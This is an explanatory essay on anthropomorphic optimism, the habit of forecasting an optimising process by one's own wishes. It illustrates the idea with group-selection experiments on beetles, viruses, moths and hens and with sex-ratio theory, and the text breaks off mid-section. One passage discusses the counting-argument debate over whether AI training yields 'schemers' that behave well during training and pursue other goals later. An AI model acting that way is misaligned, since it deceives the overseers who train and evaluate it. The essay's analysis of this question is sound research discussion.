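# Predicting What Optimising Processes Produce When They Do Not Share Human Preferences

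## The argument against forecasting by one's own preferences

Anthropomorphic optimism is the habit of expecting a process to produce the results the forecaster would like. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the habit and tried to explain it in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). He had in mind processes that search through alternatives and keep some of them, such as natural selection, markets and the training of AI systems. People often predict what such a process will produce by consulting their own wishes, usually without noticing.

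Wanting a process to do X is evidence that it will do X only if a causal route runs from that wish, or from other people's similar wishes, to whatever decides the outcome. A customer who wants rye bread and has the money for it has some reason to expect rye bread in the shops, because bakers keep baking what such customers pay for. The same customer's wish for a mild winter is no evidence about the winter. Yudkowsky complains that people keep forecasting from their wishes where no such causal route exists.

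### Criteria and preferences

An optimising process generates alternatives and keeps or amplifies some of them by a criterion, whether or not a mind directs it. Its selection criterion is the property that actually decides which alternatives stay, though people tend to describe a process by the purpose they have for it. Its reachable outcomes are the alternatives it can generate from where it starts, with the variation and time it has. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from most to least wanted by a given person or agent. A selection criterion also ranks outcomes, so one can loosely speak of a process's "ordering" even when nothing in the process wants anything.

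Poppies, grass and plantain (a weed that grows flat against the soil) all seed themselves in a lawn that a gardener mows every week. The gardener would rank the poppies first and the plantain last. Weekly mowing reverses the order, because a plant lasts only if it can regrow from below the height of the blade. The plantain is barely damaged, the grass recovers, and the poppies lose their stems before they can set seed. The gardener would like orchids even more than poppies, but no orchid seed has landed there, so orchids are not a reachable outcome. Although the gardener does the mowing, the gardener's preferences do not determine which plants survive it.

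Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) proposes measuring how strongly a process optimises by the fraction of possible states that rank at least as high as the one that came about. If that fraction is one in a million, the process has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. The calculation requires an ordering of the states, and the mown lawn would score well by the blade's ordering and badly by the gardener's. Some processes have no consistent ordering. For example, one gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Yudkowsky does not count such cycles as optimisation.

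According to the same essay, someone who knows what an agent prefers, and thinks the agent is capable, should expect outcomes that the agent ranks highly. For example, a spectator who cannot predict any of the chess computer Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Anthropomorphic optimism is the mistake of forecasting this way with one's own preferences in place of the agent's.

### How natural selection, markets and AI training select

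Natural selection works on heritable differences between organisms. These differences come from mutation and the reshuffling of genes, which occur regardless of whether they help. Variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation, and over many generations the small differences accumulate. *Optimization* calls this "the non-chance retention of chance mutations". Nobody chose the number of surviving offspring as the criterion. Selection can reach fewer outcomes than it might seem, because every step has to start from an organism that already lives and breeds.

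In a market, firms try out goods, prices and methods. Those that bring in more money than they cost continue, and competitors copy them, while the others lose money until their owners give up. The criterion is profit. Human wants affect the outcome because buyers pay for what they want, but only in proportion to what each buyer can spend, so a want that nobody can pay for has no effect.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers "grow" the model rather than write rules for its answers, to use the word in *The persona selection model* by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the real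 continuation would have been slightly more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining selects among neighbouring settings of the same weights, rather than among rival models, and the criterion is accuracy of prediction. Predicting a falsehood therefore counts as success if the document contains it.

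Further training turns the predictor into an assistant, partly through more practice on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer is given a score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main forms, one in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the answers and one in which it comes from an automatic check, for instance on whether a mathematical answer is right. Both rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it has to start from what pretraining has made likely.

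### The missing entries on the forecaster's list

Yudkowsky gives the example of some biologists before 1966 who expected predators to restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. When Michael Wade later set up laboratory conditions that should have favoured such restraint, flour beetles instead evolved cannibalism, which nobody had thought of.

Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, republished in edited form on the website Read the Sequences, starts from how a brain looks for a plan. In a tribe that knows food will soon run short, someone might propose that every couple stop at one child. It would not occur to this person that everyone could have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's, especially the girls, or that the tribe could hop everywhere on one leg. The space of conceivable plans is enormous, and nearly all of them are dreadful by the planner's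 standards, so a brain that examined them one at a time would never reach a decision. Instead, the brain goes more or less straight to the region where the good plans are and does not even formulate the rest, which is a great strength when people are making their own plans.

An option ranks high or low only under some ordering, and natural selection's ordering differs from the planner's. Genes for breeding as much as possible and eating other parents' young would rapidly replace genes for restraint. Yudkowsky adds that the two kinds of mutation seem about equally simple, so natural selection has no obvious tendency to reach the kinder one first.

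When the same brain tries to forecast what natural selection will do about a food shortage, it comes up with the plans it would have come up with for the tribe. The forecaster may weigh these plans fairly and still be wrong, because the actual outcome was never among them. This makes the argument more troubling than an ordinary warning about wishful thinking. Wishful thinking, as people usually understand it, biases how someone weighs the possibilities they have considered. A careful person can try to correct that bias, but it is much harder to correct for a possibility that never came to mind.

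In *Contaminated by Optimism* (6 August 2008), Yudkowsky argues that forecasters should, as far as possible, not let hope suggest a hypothesis in the first place. Ordinary scientific practice allows an idea to come from anywhere, as long as somebody tests it afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks this is too lenient when there are many possibilities and the forecaster knows little, because people look for support for whatever idea they already have and stop looking once they reach a conclusion they like. He would rather forecasters reasoned forward from the mechanism without aiming for a particular conclusion.

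A commenter on the original essay, J Thomas, objected that humans have thought of the harsher plan. Peoples short of resources have enslaved their neighbours, made them work to feed the masters' children and stopped them from raising their own. On this view, Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about humans. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of it, only that it would not occur to "you" and had not occurred to the biologists. This reply narrows the claim and improves the argument. Humans in general do think of cruel options, but each person overlooks those that someone with their upbringing and in their society would rank low. A forecaster from a harsher century might therefore have thought of more options.

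### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

Yudkowsky's second claim is that people seldom abandon the inference "I would do it this way, so evolution will too" when told that evolution does not think, though they should. Instead of discarding the conclusion and starting again, they look for another reason why evolution, or any possible AI, must produce the same result. He compares this to erasing everything above the bottom line of an argument and writing in new support for it. In his account, the biologists' new support was group selection, which is change in a population's heritable traits caused by some groups surviving or reproducing more than others. They argued that groups of restrained predators would outlast greedy ones, so restraint would still spread.

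*Fake Optimization Criteria*, the edited version of an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, suggests that people do this because tribal politics gave humans a knack for arguing from almost any goal to almost any action. People who could persuade the tribe that its welfare required a rival's execution left more descendants than the rival. The 2008 essay adds that people argue more persuasively for what they believe, so humans came to sincerely believe that their own favoured policies serve other people's goals. Such arguments can change what a tribe does, but they can't change what natural selection produces, because it has no mind to persuade.

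The evolutionary story is the weakest part of the argument. Michael Vassar, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that most people detect lies at roughly the rate of chance, in which case sincerity gives a speaker little advantage. There are plainer explanations that require no theory about tribal executions. For example, Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, attributes people's tendency to read human psychology into animals to unconscious reasoning shortcuts. The main argument holds whichever explanation is right, because it requires only the observation that people defend conclusions after losing their original reason for them.

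That observation is harder to establish than Yudkowsky's telling suggests. He infers that the biologists began from a picture they found attractive, but he admits in *Contaminated by Optimism* that he never knew them. His confidence comes from having made similar mistakes about AI as a teenager and having watched others make them since. Besides, a second reason for an old conclusion can be a good one. A better test of a reason than its history is whether it refers to the process's own criterion, and whether someone with no stake in the answer would reach the same conclusion from it.

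This is also why *Fake Optimization Criteria* recommends evolutionary biology as a training ground. In human affairs it is very hard to settle which action best serves a goal. One person can argue that a ruler who cared only for the country would resign, the ruler's supporters can argue the opposite, and no experiment will decide between them. Natural selection follows one known criterion, unaffected by sympathy, and people can inspect its results in a laboratory.

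### Three mistakes that look alike

Forecasters may wrongly expect an optimising process to do what they would do themselves, what they would like it to do, or what its designers intended. These are different errors, though a single forecast can contain all three.

Self-projection, predicting that another agent will choose what the predictor would choose, can produce pessimistic predictions as well as optimistic ones. A card player who bluffs constantly, and therefore suspects everyone else of bluffing, is projecting and expects something unwelcome. The method often works between people. The entry on anthropomorphism at LessWrong, a discussion site that carries Yudkowsky's essays, describes asking what one would do oneself as a helpful and even bias-correcting way to predict other humans. It rejects the method for things that lack the detailed structure evolution gave the human brain.

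Anthropomorphic optimism means predicting the result one prefers. An investor who expects shares to rise because a fall would be ruinous does this without imagining what it would be like to be the stock market. Read the Sequences' *Anthropomorphic Optimism* closes with a definition that fits this case: the optimist ranks the possibilities by personal preference, selects one near the top, "and somehow that outcome ends up as your prediction". Earlier, the essay is closer to describing self-projection, with a biologist who reasons from how he would build predators if he were in charge. His example combines the two errors because restraint is both what he would choose and what he would enjoy seeing, whereas the card player's example separates them.

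Some forecasters rely on the designers' intentions: they read what a company wants its chatbot to be like and predict that the chatbot will be like that. They can make this mistake without sharing the company's wishes or having any of their own. It has no equivalent in forecasts about natural selection, which has no designers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Assistant axis* that even the people who shape its models' assistant character do not fully know what that character is. They can try to instil values, but associations beyond their direct control also shape the result. Some developers write a "constitution" for a model, a document setting out the principles they want it to follow. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on training models with human feedback, stresses that such a document is an input to training and not a statement of how the model finally behaves. Designers' intentions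 are still useful as evidence, since designers choose the data and the scoring with them in mind.

### Whether to expect the worst instead

Yudkowsky's argument about shortlists rules out "I would like that" as grounds for a forecast, but it gives no reason to expect a bad outcome. Similarly, a sailor who finds that the ship's barometer has been stuck at "fair" for years loses a reason to expect good weather but gains no reason to expect a storm. The forecaster still has to work from the process's criterion and the outcomes it can reach, and the result may be something people would like.

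*Contaminated by Optimism* gives a separate argument for pessimism, based on counting. Good outcomes are specific. If it takes 10 bits of information to single one out, equivalent to ten yes-or-no questions that must all come out right, a process with no connection to the forecaster's wishes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. Each added requirement, such as that people live well and not merely survive, lowers the chance further.

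In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attacked this style of reasoning as it appears in a related argument. That argument holds that training will probably produce "schemers" (AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later) because more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument with a false conclusion. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits. Of all the functions that give the right sum for 992 of those pairs, practically every one gives wrong answers for nearly all the others. By counting, then, a neural network trained on 992 sums should be hopeless at the rest. But real networks do learn to add, so training does not draw at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

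A later essay, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, traces the difficulty to the word "random", using Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives one third, picking a random point along a radius as its midpoint gives one half, and picking its midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter. The question therefore has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. One reader replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any specification. The author responded that a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could build something at least as intelligent as a mouse would include legs, yet selection has no great difficulty in producing them. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still accepts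 that counting gives some evidence, but distrusts confident predictions about AI motives in either direction.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is sound when a process is unrelated to what the forecaster wants, but it cannot show that any particular process is unrelated. Legs are common because they help animals survive and breed, and features that people want will likewise be common wherever they help a candidate meet the process's selection criterion. AI training is plainly connected to what people want, since people produce most of the text and part of the reward. Counting possible goals cannot establish how much of what people want carries over into the trained system.

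## Predators that were expected to limit their own breeding

Foxes that eat every rabbit in their territory will starve. Some biologists expected predators to avoid this by breeding less. The best known was the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, who published a book on the idea in 1962. Yudkowsky also names Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Read the Sequences).

Wynne-Edwards had a mechanism in mind, rather than just assuming that nature is harmonious. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997), a set of university lecture notes, sets out the reasoning. A group of animals that strips its food supply is likely to die out. Groups differ in how far their members hold back from breeding, and part of the difference is genetic. Groups with more restraint therefore last longer, and their descendants can settle the land left empty when less restrained groups die out. If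 this happens often enough, restraint spreads through the species even though it leaves each restrained animal with fewer offspring.

The biologists also had a real pattern to explain, since lions and elephants have few young at a time while frogs and spiders have many. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* suggested that they could have started from this observation. If so, their wrong explanation was an ordinary scientific mistake. Yudkowsky's account, that they began from a picture they found attractive, may still be true of some of them.

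The American biologist George Williams, whose 1966 critique did much to turn the field against Wynne-Edwards, explained small families differently. Replying to another commenter, Yudkowsky says Williams showed that apparent cases of restraint closely match what would maximise an individual's own reproduction. Suppose a bird can lay eight small eggs, each with a 25% chance of producing a surviving chick, or four large ones with a 60% chance each. The small eggs yield two survivors on average and the large ones 2.4, so natural selection will favour the bird that lays four, whether or not its neighbours benefit.

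### Gaining overall while losing in every group

Williams and the British biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a trait can be good for a group and still disappear from it. In a simplified example, two valleys have 100 foxes each, and young foxes always inherit their parent's breeding habits. Most foxes in the north valley are restrained, so rabbits are plentiful, and a restrained fox leaves 2 surviving young while an unrestrained one leaves 2.5. Most foxes in the south valley are unrestrained, so rabbits are scarce, and a restrained fox leaves 0.8 surviving young while an unrestrained one leaves 1. In both valleys, an unrestrained fox leaves a quarter more surviving young than a restrained neighbour.

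| | Restrained adults | Unrestrained adults | Restrained young | Unrestrained young | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North valley | 80 | 20 | 160 | 50 | 80% → 76% |
| South valley | 20 | 80 | 16 | 80 | 20% → 17% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 176 | 130 | 50% → 58% |

The restrained foxes' share falls within each valley but rises overall, because the north valley produces more than twice as many young as the south. Wynne-Edwards was right that this can happen, but it depends on the valleys being different. If the young scatter evenly over both valleys, every fox has the same mixture of neighbours, and the unrestrained foxes simply raise a quarter more young. The restrained share then falls to 52% in the next generation and 46% in the one after. Restraint does not last if the young stay at home either, because its share keeps falling in both valleys. It lasts only if new groups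 made up almost entirely of restrained foxes keep forming, for instance when a few siblings at a time settle in an empty valley.

Maynard Smith built a model of this kind in 1964, with mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds each colony, the colony breeds for several generations, and then all the mice leave and mix before founding new colonies. In any haystack with both aggressive and timid mice, the timid ones disappear before the mixing, so they persist only in colonies that had no aggressive founder. Sinervo adds that animals breed far more often than whole groups die out, so selection within groups usually takes effect before selection between groups can reverse it. Migration weakens selection between groups further because, according to a University of Utah lecture, it makes groups more alike without reducing the differences between individuals.

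Yudkowsky's essay gives the condition for restraint to spread as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the reproduction an animal loses by holding back, B is what its neighbours gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbours. If a fox that holds back raises one fewer surviving cub and its neighbours raise five more in total, C/B is 0.2. Restraint would then spread if the neighbours were half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25, but not if they were first cousins, at 0.125.

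The essay also describes a simulation in which altruists and selfish animals coexist. Altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, groups made up only of altruists do twice as well as groups with none, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the dead. Selfishness takes over completely if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss doubles to 6%. If the loss is above 10%, altruism needs groups of about five. Yudkowsky concedes that group selection is mathematically possible, but he thinks it implausible that foxes restraining their breeding would meet such conditions.

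A gene in wild mice does seem to meet these conditions. Male mice with one copy of the t-allele pass it on in 85–95% of their sperm instead of the usual half, but males with two copies are sterile. According to Sinervo, the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the gene should reach a frequency of 0.70, but the observed frequency was 0.36. The proposed explanation is that mice live in small groups, usually with two males. If both males are sterile, the group dies out and its copies of the gene are lost. Groups this small differ greatly by chance, and they die out fast enough to lower the gene's frequency.

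### Wade's flour beetles

In the 1970s the American biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory. His 1976 paper, *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, describes how he kept separate populations of a flour beetle and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control treatment he did not select between populations, so only competition among beetles living together could change them.

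The controls shrank from over 200 adults to near 50 in nine intervals, which Wade attributed to strong selection on individuals. The selected lines diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) gives the averages after nine rounds as 178 adults in the lines selected for large populations and 20 in those selected for small ones. So the lines selected for large populations ended with three to four times as many beetles as the controls, but no more than the controls had at the start. Selection between populations had mostly prevented a decline that selection within them would otherwise have caused.

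Wade's results surprised theorists, who had expected selection between groups to be weak. The way he founded the populations partly explains the results. In a 1977 paper he described another treatment, in which populations went extinct at random and beetles from the surviving ones recolonised the empty places. This alone turned a large part of the variation in adult numbers into variation between populations. A few founders never exactly represent the population they come from, and their descendants all share whatever peculiarities they brought. Group selection needs such differences between populations, and random extinction supplied them without favouring any trait.

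Much of the difference in numbers came from cannibalism. Flour beetles eat eggs and other young of their own species, which gives them food and removes competitors. Wade examined the characteristics of his selected lines in a 1979 paper. According to Goldsby and colleagues' summary of the evidence, cannibalism was lower in the lines selected for large populations and higher in those selected for small ones. Eating its neighbours' eggs benefits a beetle in a crowded container, but it made a population less likely to be kept when Wade was selecting for large ones.

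Research on a related species, *Tribolium confusum*, suggests why cannibalism responded so readily to selection. Giray, Luyten, MacPherson and Stevens (2001) studied laboratory strains with high and low rates of cannibalism, which had remained distinct for over two decades without any selection to keep them apart. The differences are therefore genetic, so selection can act on them. Cannibalism can also affect population size more than egg-laying does, so a forecast based only on birth rates can get the direction of change wrong. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* reports experiments in which a mineral dust made beetles lay fewer eggs, yet their populations grew, largely because the adult females ate fewer of the eggs.

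### How well the beetles fit the moral

In Yudkowsky's retelling, Wade selected for small populations and "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". The central point about cannibalism is correct, but the retelling omits the lines that Wade selected for large populations. Those lines are just as relevant to the argument, because in them selection between groups produced beetles that cannibalized less.

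Wade's abstract lists cannibalism as one of several changes responsible "in part" for the differences in population size, along with changes in fecundity (the number of eggs or young an animal produces), developmental time and body weight. Some reduction in breeding may therefore have evolved alongside the cannibalism, so Yudkowsky's flat "No" to the question of whether the insects restrained their breeding is too strong.

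The detail about female larvae is doubtful, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky used it again in his 2008 example of the hungry tribe. His only reference for the beetles is Wade's 1976 paper, whose abstract mentions cannibalism but not the sex of the victims. Adult females do much of the egg-eating in *Tribolium confusum*, so someone may have mistaken the sex of the cannibals for the sex of the victims, but this is a guess.

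A larger difficulty is that Wade's low lines did not reproduce the situation Wynne-Edwards had described, in which groups survive by not exhausting their food. Wade selected for few adults on the day of the count, so any habit that lowered that number would be favoured. Eating eggs and laying fewer eggs both lower it, but eating eggs benefits the individual that does it, while laying fewer puts the individual at a disadvantage. Where both habits vary, one would expect cannibalism to spread faster. The controls support this, since their numbers fell steeply even though nobody was selecting for small populations.

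Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Sinervo presents the experiment as a success for group selection that altered the beetles' "self-limiting capabilities", though only under stringent conditions. *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* argues that the low lines prove Wynne-Edwards's side right, because a small population spares its prey regardless of how it became small. Another reader replied that the original theory concerned traits that harm the individual and help the group, which does not describe eating a rival's eggs. Both arguments have some merit. A forecast only that the populations would shrink would have been correct, but the biologists also predicted how predators would keep their numbers down, and Wade's beetles give reason to doubt that part.

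### Restraint in viruses and moths

Restraint did evolve in a later experiment. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues spread the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a virus that infects it, T4, over a large network of small populations, and varied how the bacteria and viruses migrated between them. Two kinds of virus emerged, which the researchers called "rapacious" and "prudent". Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones wherever the two shared hosts, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had the hosts to themselves. The rapacious kind evolved when migration was unrestricted, while the prudent kind dominated when viruses could reach only nearby populations.

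The arithmetic of the two valleys also applies to the viruses. With local migration, a prudent virus's descendants mostly stay among other prudent viruses and use the hosts it has spared. With long-distance migration, rapacious viruses keep reaching those hosts. Wynne-Edwards's forecast would have been right under local migration, even though nothing about a virus makes it more likely than a fox to restrain itself.

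Even a little migration weakened the effect of selection between groups in experiments by Goldsby and colleagues, who used computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program could speed up its own copying by performing one of five tasks, some of which sped it up more than others. The researchers periodically compared groups, five at a time, and copied the one that performed the widest variety of tasks. Each program therefore did best by performing the most rewarding task, but its group did best if the members covered all five. With no migration, groups evolved to perform 4.5 of the five tasks on average. When 5% of offspring landed in a different group, the average fell to 3.0, and at 20% it was 2.1. In groups that combined several lineages, the programs with the most rewarding tasks also evolved to limit their own reproduction, which allowed the other lineages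 to survive.

In *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*, Boots, Childs and colleagues (2021) tested how limited movement affects cannibalism. Larvae of the Indian meal moth live inside their food and eat one another. The researchers prepared the food in five thicknesses by varying the amount of glycerol, after checking that this had no significant effect on the insects' weight or speed of development. Larvae in the thicker food moved on average less than half as far as those in the thinnest. Since female moths lay their eggs in clutches, a larva that hardly moves has mostly siblings for neighbours.

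Boots and colleagues kept three populations at each thickness for about ten generations. They then raised descendants of all fifteen on the same standard food, put larvae together in pairs and checked after four hours whether one had eaten the other. Cannibalism was less common in larvae whose ancestors had lived in thicker food. A larva that eats whatever it meets destroys more copies of its own genes when it lives among siblings, so the habit spreads less easily there, even if the moths don't recognise their relatives.

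The evidence from the moths is only suggestive. The trend across the five treatments was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but leaving out any one treatment made it non-significant, although the slope stayed much the same. The thickest food also supported fewer moths, and the lower density might itself have changed how much a moth gained from cannibalism. Sinervo describes a supporting experiment by David Pfennig, in which tiger salamander larvae ate each other least when they shared a tub with full siblings and most when they were unrelated. The salamanders apparently recognise their kin, so an individual's behaviour changes with its company, whereas in the moths the inherited tendency itself had changed.

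*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017) describes an exception to the rule these results might suggest, that local living produces gentler creatures. Theorists had predicted that parasites with few hosts within reach would evolve to spread less readily, and many assumed that such parasites would also do their hosts less harm. The study used a virus that has to kill its bacterial host to spread. Some strains killed in about 29 minutes and others in about 37. The fast strains competed better inside a shared host but were worse at getting to new ones, so a virus could evolve to spread less readily by killing sooner.

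The researchers let both kinds of virus compete in sets of small wells, moving some to fresh bacteria every 8 hours and others only every 24, by which time hosts had become scarcer. Where hosts were scarce, the viruses ended up killing them in about 28 minutes, whether each well had started with one strain or two. Where hosts were more plentiful and each well had started with a single strain, the average was about 31 minutes. Scarcity favoured low transmission, as the theory predicted, but it did so by favouring the more aggressive strains. Leggett and colleagues still call this using hosts "prudently", though few people who hoped for prudent parasites would have meant ones that kill faster.

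They also explain why their result does not overturn the earlier ones. The experiment lasted about 20 viral generations and selected among existing strains. Among those strains, the less transmissible viruses killed fast, so selection could not produce a virus that killed slowly and also transmitted poorly. With different starting strains, the same scarcity of hosts might have favoured a milder virus.

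### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders have used selection between groups in practice. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers have traditionally trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an alternative that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

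Marín, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, add that over the same generations average egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen, and average survival rose from 169 to 348 days. The birds' mortality was no higher than the 9.1% among hens that lived alone.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a prominent defender of group selection, tells a more dramatic story in Prosocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 14*. In his version, Muir bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage. These hens had laid well by bullying their cage-mates, and after six generations their descendants were "a nation of psychopaths" whose egg production had collapsed.

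Muir's abstract describes a different comparison, with an unselected control line kept in one-bird cages. A companion paper by Craig and Muir (1996), also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the behaviour of the selected line, the unselected control and a commercial strain, each in single cages and in cages of twelve. Breeders had selected the commercial strain for high production, so it is the closest match to Wilson's second line. But it had a separate history, and nobody had bred it from the same birds by picking the best layer in each cage.

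The discrepancy matters because it bears on why Muir's method worked. Critics say that his hens demonstrate kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits relatives who carry the same genes, since the birds in a cage were sisters or half-sisters. Wilson answers that the hens were siblings under both methods, so kinship cannot explain why one method worked and the other failed. That answer holds only if the second line existed. Going by the comparisons in the two abstracts, Muir's success could be due as much to housing relatives together as to selecting whole cages.

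Wilson's account of what happens when breeders select individuals is still plausible. According to *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), selecting individual plants for large leaves has produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a strong tendency to emigrate has produced lines that emigrated less. In these cases the trait depended partly on an individual's neighbours. A plant may have the largest leaves because it stunts the plants around it, and if a plot is sown entirely with its offspring, they will stunt each other.

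Of these experiments, Muir's came closest to producing what its designer wanted. Muir wanted hens that could live together, so he chose which families would breed by how well their members fared together. A hen could still gain by pecking a rival, but a family of peckers left no descendants.

### What the 280 studies support

Biologists still disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Marín and colleagues set out to refute the view that selection above the individual level lacks evidence. They prefer the term "multilevel selection", for selection that acts at two or more levels at once, such as among beetles and among populations of beetles. They started with 2,950 articles and discarded those that were on unrelated subjects, had no data, or mentioned group selection only as a possible explanation. After adding articles from a second search, they had 280 studies, of which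 180 were experiments and 100 came from the field.

In the review, Marín and colleagues count a study as "support" if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if selection on individuals proved stronger, as it did in some of the 280. They also count cases in which an individual's reproduction depends on the characteristics of its group, even if no group dies out or founds another. For example, a short plant that sets less seed because its neighbours are tall can qualify. Someone could therefore accept all the studies and still think Wynne-Edwards was wrong about predators.

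The review's method also cannot be used to estimate how common group selection is. It excluded papers whose authors were unsure, and the experiments show what happens when a researcher imposes selection on groups, not how often this happens in nature. *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), an announcement from Wade's own Indiana University, reports that the reviewers acknowledge a probable publication bias against studies that found no group effect. They also think they missed many relevant studies, since some biologists avoid the term "group selection" because of its reputation. Wade co-wrote the review, and his beetle study is the earliest it includes, so the review is partly his defence of a research tradition he founded.

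The field measurements are more informative about nature. In 21 studies, Marín and colleagues could compare how an organism's own size and the average size of its neighbours affected its reproduction. The results varied widely. In a study of jewelweed, an American wildflower, group-level selection was stronger than selection on individuals and opposed it. In other species the two worked in the same direction, or selection on individuals was much stronger. These data do not fit the rule that individual advantage always prevails or the older belief that animals generally act for the good of the group.

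Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Tooby (2023), in *On THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION*, would like to ban the term "group selection" because people use it for several distinct theories. "Selfish" causes similar confusion. Tooby points out that a mother who sacrifices herself for her children is selfish in the biologists' sense, because she is promoting her own reproduction. Boots and colleagues attribute their moth results to kinship, while Marín and colleagues would treat similar cases as multilevel selection. Goldsby and colleagues say both descriptions can apply to the same evolutionary process, but Marín and colleagues deny that the two are mathematically equivalent.

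Accounts also differ on why biologists rejected group selection in the 1960s. Marín and colleagues say they did so because it seemed theoretically implausible, not because they lacked evidence. Yudkowsky says that observation settled the matter, since predators don't restrain their breeding and their populations crash all the time, but he admits he has forgotten which species the argument was about. If Marín and colleagues are right, the critics of group selection were also relying on an argument about what evolution could do before anyone had tested it in a laboratory. Their argument was better because they identified conditions that could be checked, such as group size, migration and how much restraint reduces an individual's own reproduction.

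Marín and colleagues advise biologists to investigate each case separately, and Kerr's viruses show why. The viruses evolved restraint when migration was local but not when it was unrestricted. A biologist who found restraint beautiful would have hoped for it in both cases, so knowing how far the viruses could travel would have been more useful for predicting the result. A human preference did affect the result in Muir's hen house, because Muir decided which families would breed.

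## Sex ratios that biologists predicted correctly

A herd of 10 stags and 90 hinds can produce 90 fawns a year if each hind has one, while a herd of 50 stags and 50 hinds can produce only 50. A planner who wanted plenty of deer would breed very few stags. Yet most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers, even where many of the males never mate. Anyone who expected predators to limit their breeding for the good of the species should also have expected males to be scarce.

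Charles Darwin came close to explaining the equal numbers of males and females, according to Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. Biologists usually credit the accepted explanation to the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930, though Carl Düsing had understood the main point in 1884.

### Fisher's argument for equal numbers

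Every animal has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many young in total as the females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females have 400 young between them. The average male fathers 20 and the average female bears 5, so a son gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter. If some parents have a heritable tendency to produce sons, their genes will spread and males will become more common.

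The advantage of producing sons shrinks as males become more common. With 40 males and 60 females, 400 young average 10 per male and about 7 per female. With 50 of each, they average 8 for both. If males become the majority, parents who produce daughters have the advantage instead, so the population settles at equal numbers of males and females.

In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1967) points out that polygamy makes no difference to this argument. If one male in ten does all the mating, a son will probably leave no young, but he has a one-in-ten chance of leaving ten times the average. In some bark beetles, a male cuts a chamber in a tree and up to eight females join him. Yet about half the beetles are male, and many males die without attracting a mate.

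Fisher wrote of equal "total parental expenditure" on the two sexes, in a passage quoted in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, the population should settle at two daughters to each son.

People knew that the sexes are about equally numerous before Fisher explained why, so his explanation is weak evidence that his method can forecast anything. A better test is a species in which one of his assumptions fails and the same reasoning leads to a different ratio.

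### Hamilton's formula for local mating

Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered insects and mites whose young mate where they hatch, after which only the mated daughters leave. If a single mother laid all the eggs in a patch, an extra son gives her no more grandchildren, because he only takes mates from his brothers. An extra daughter can leave and start another brood. The mother should therefore produce just enough sons to fertilise their sisters. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood has one male among about 14 young. He mates with his sisters inside their mother and usually dies before birth.

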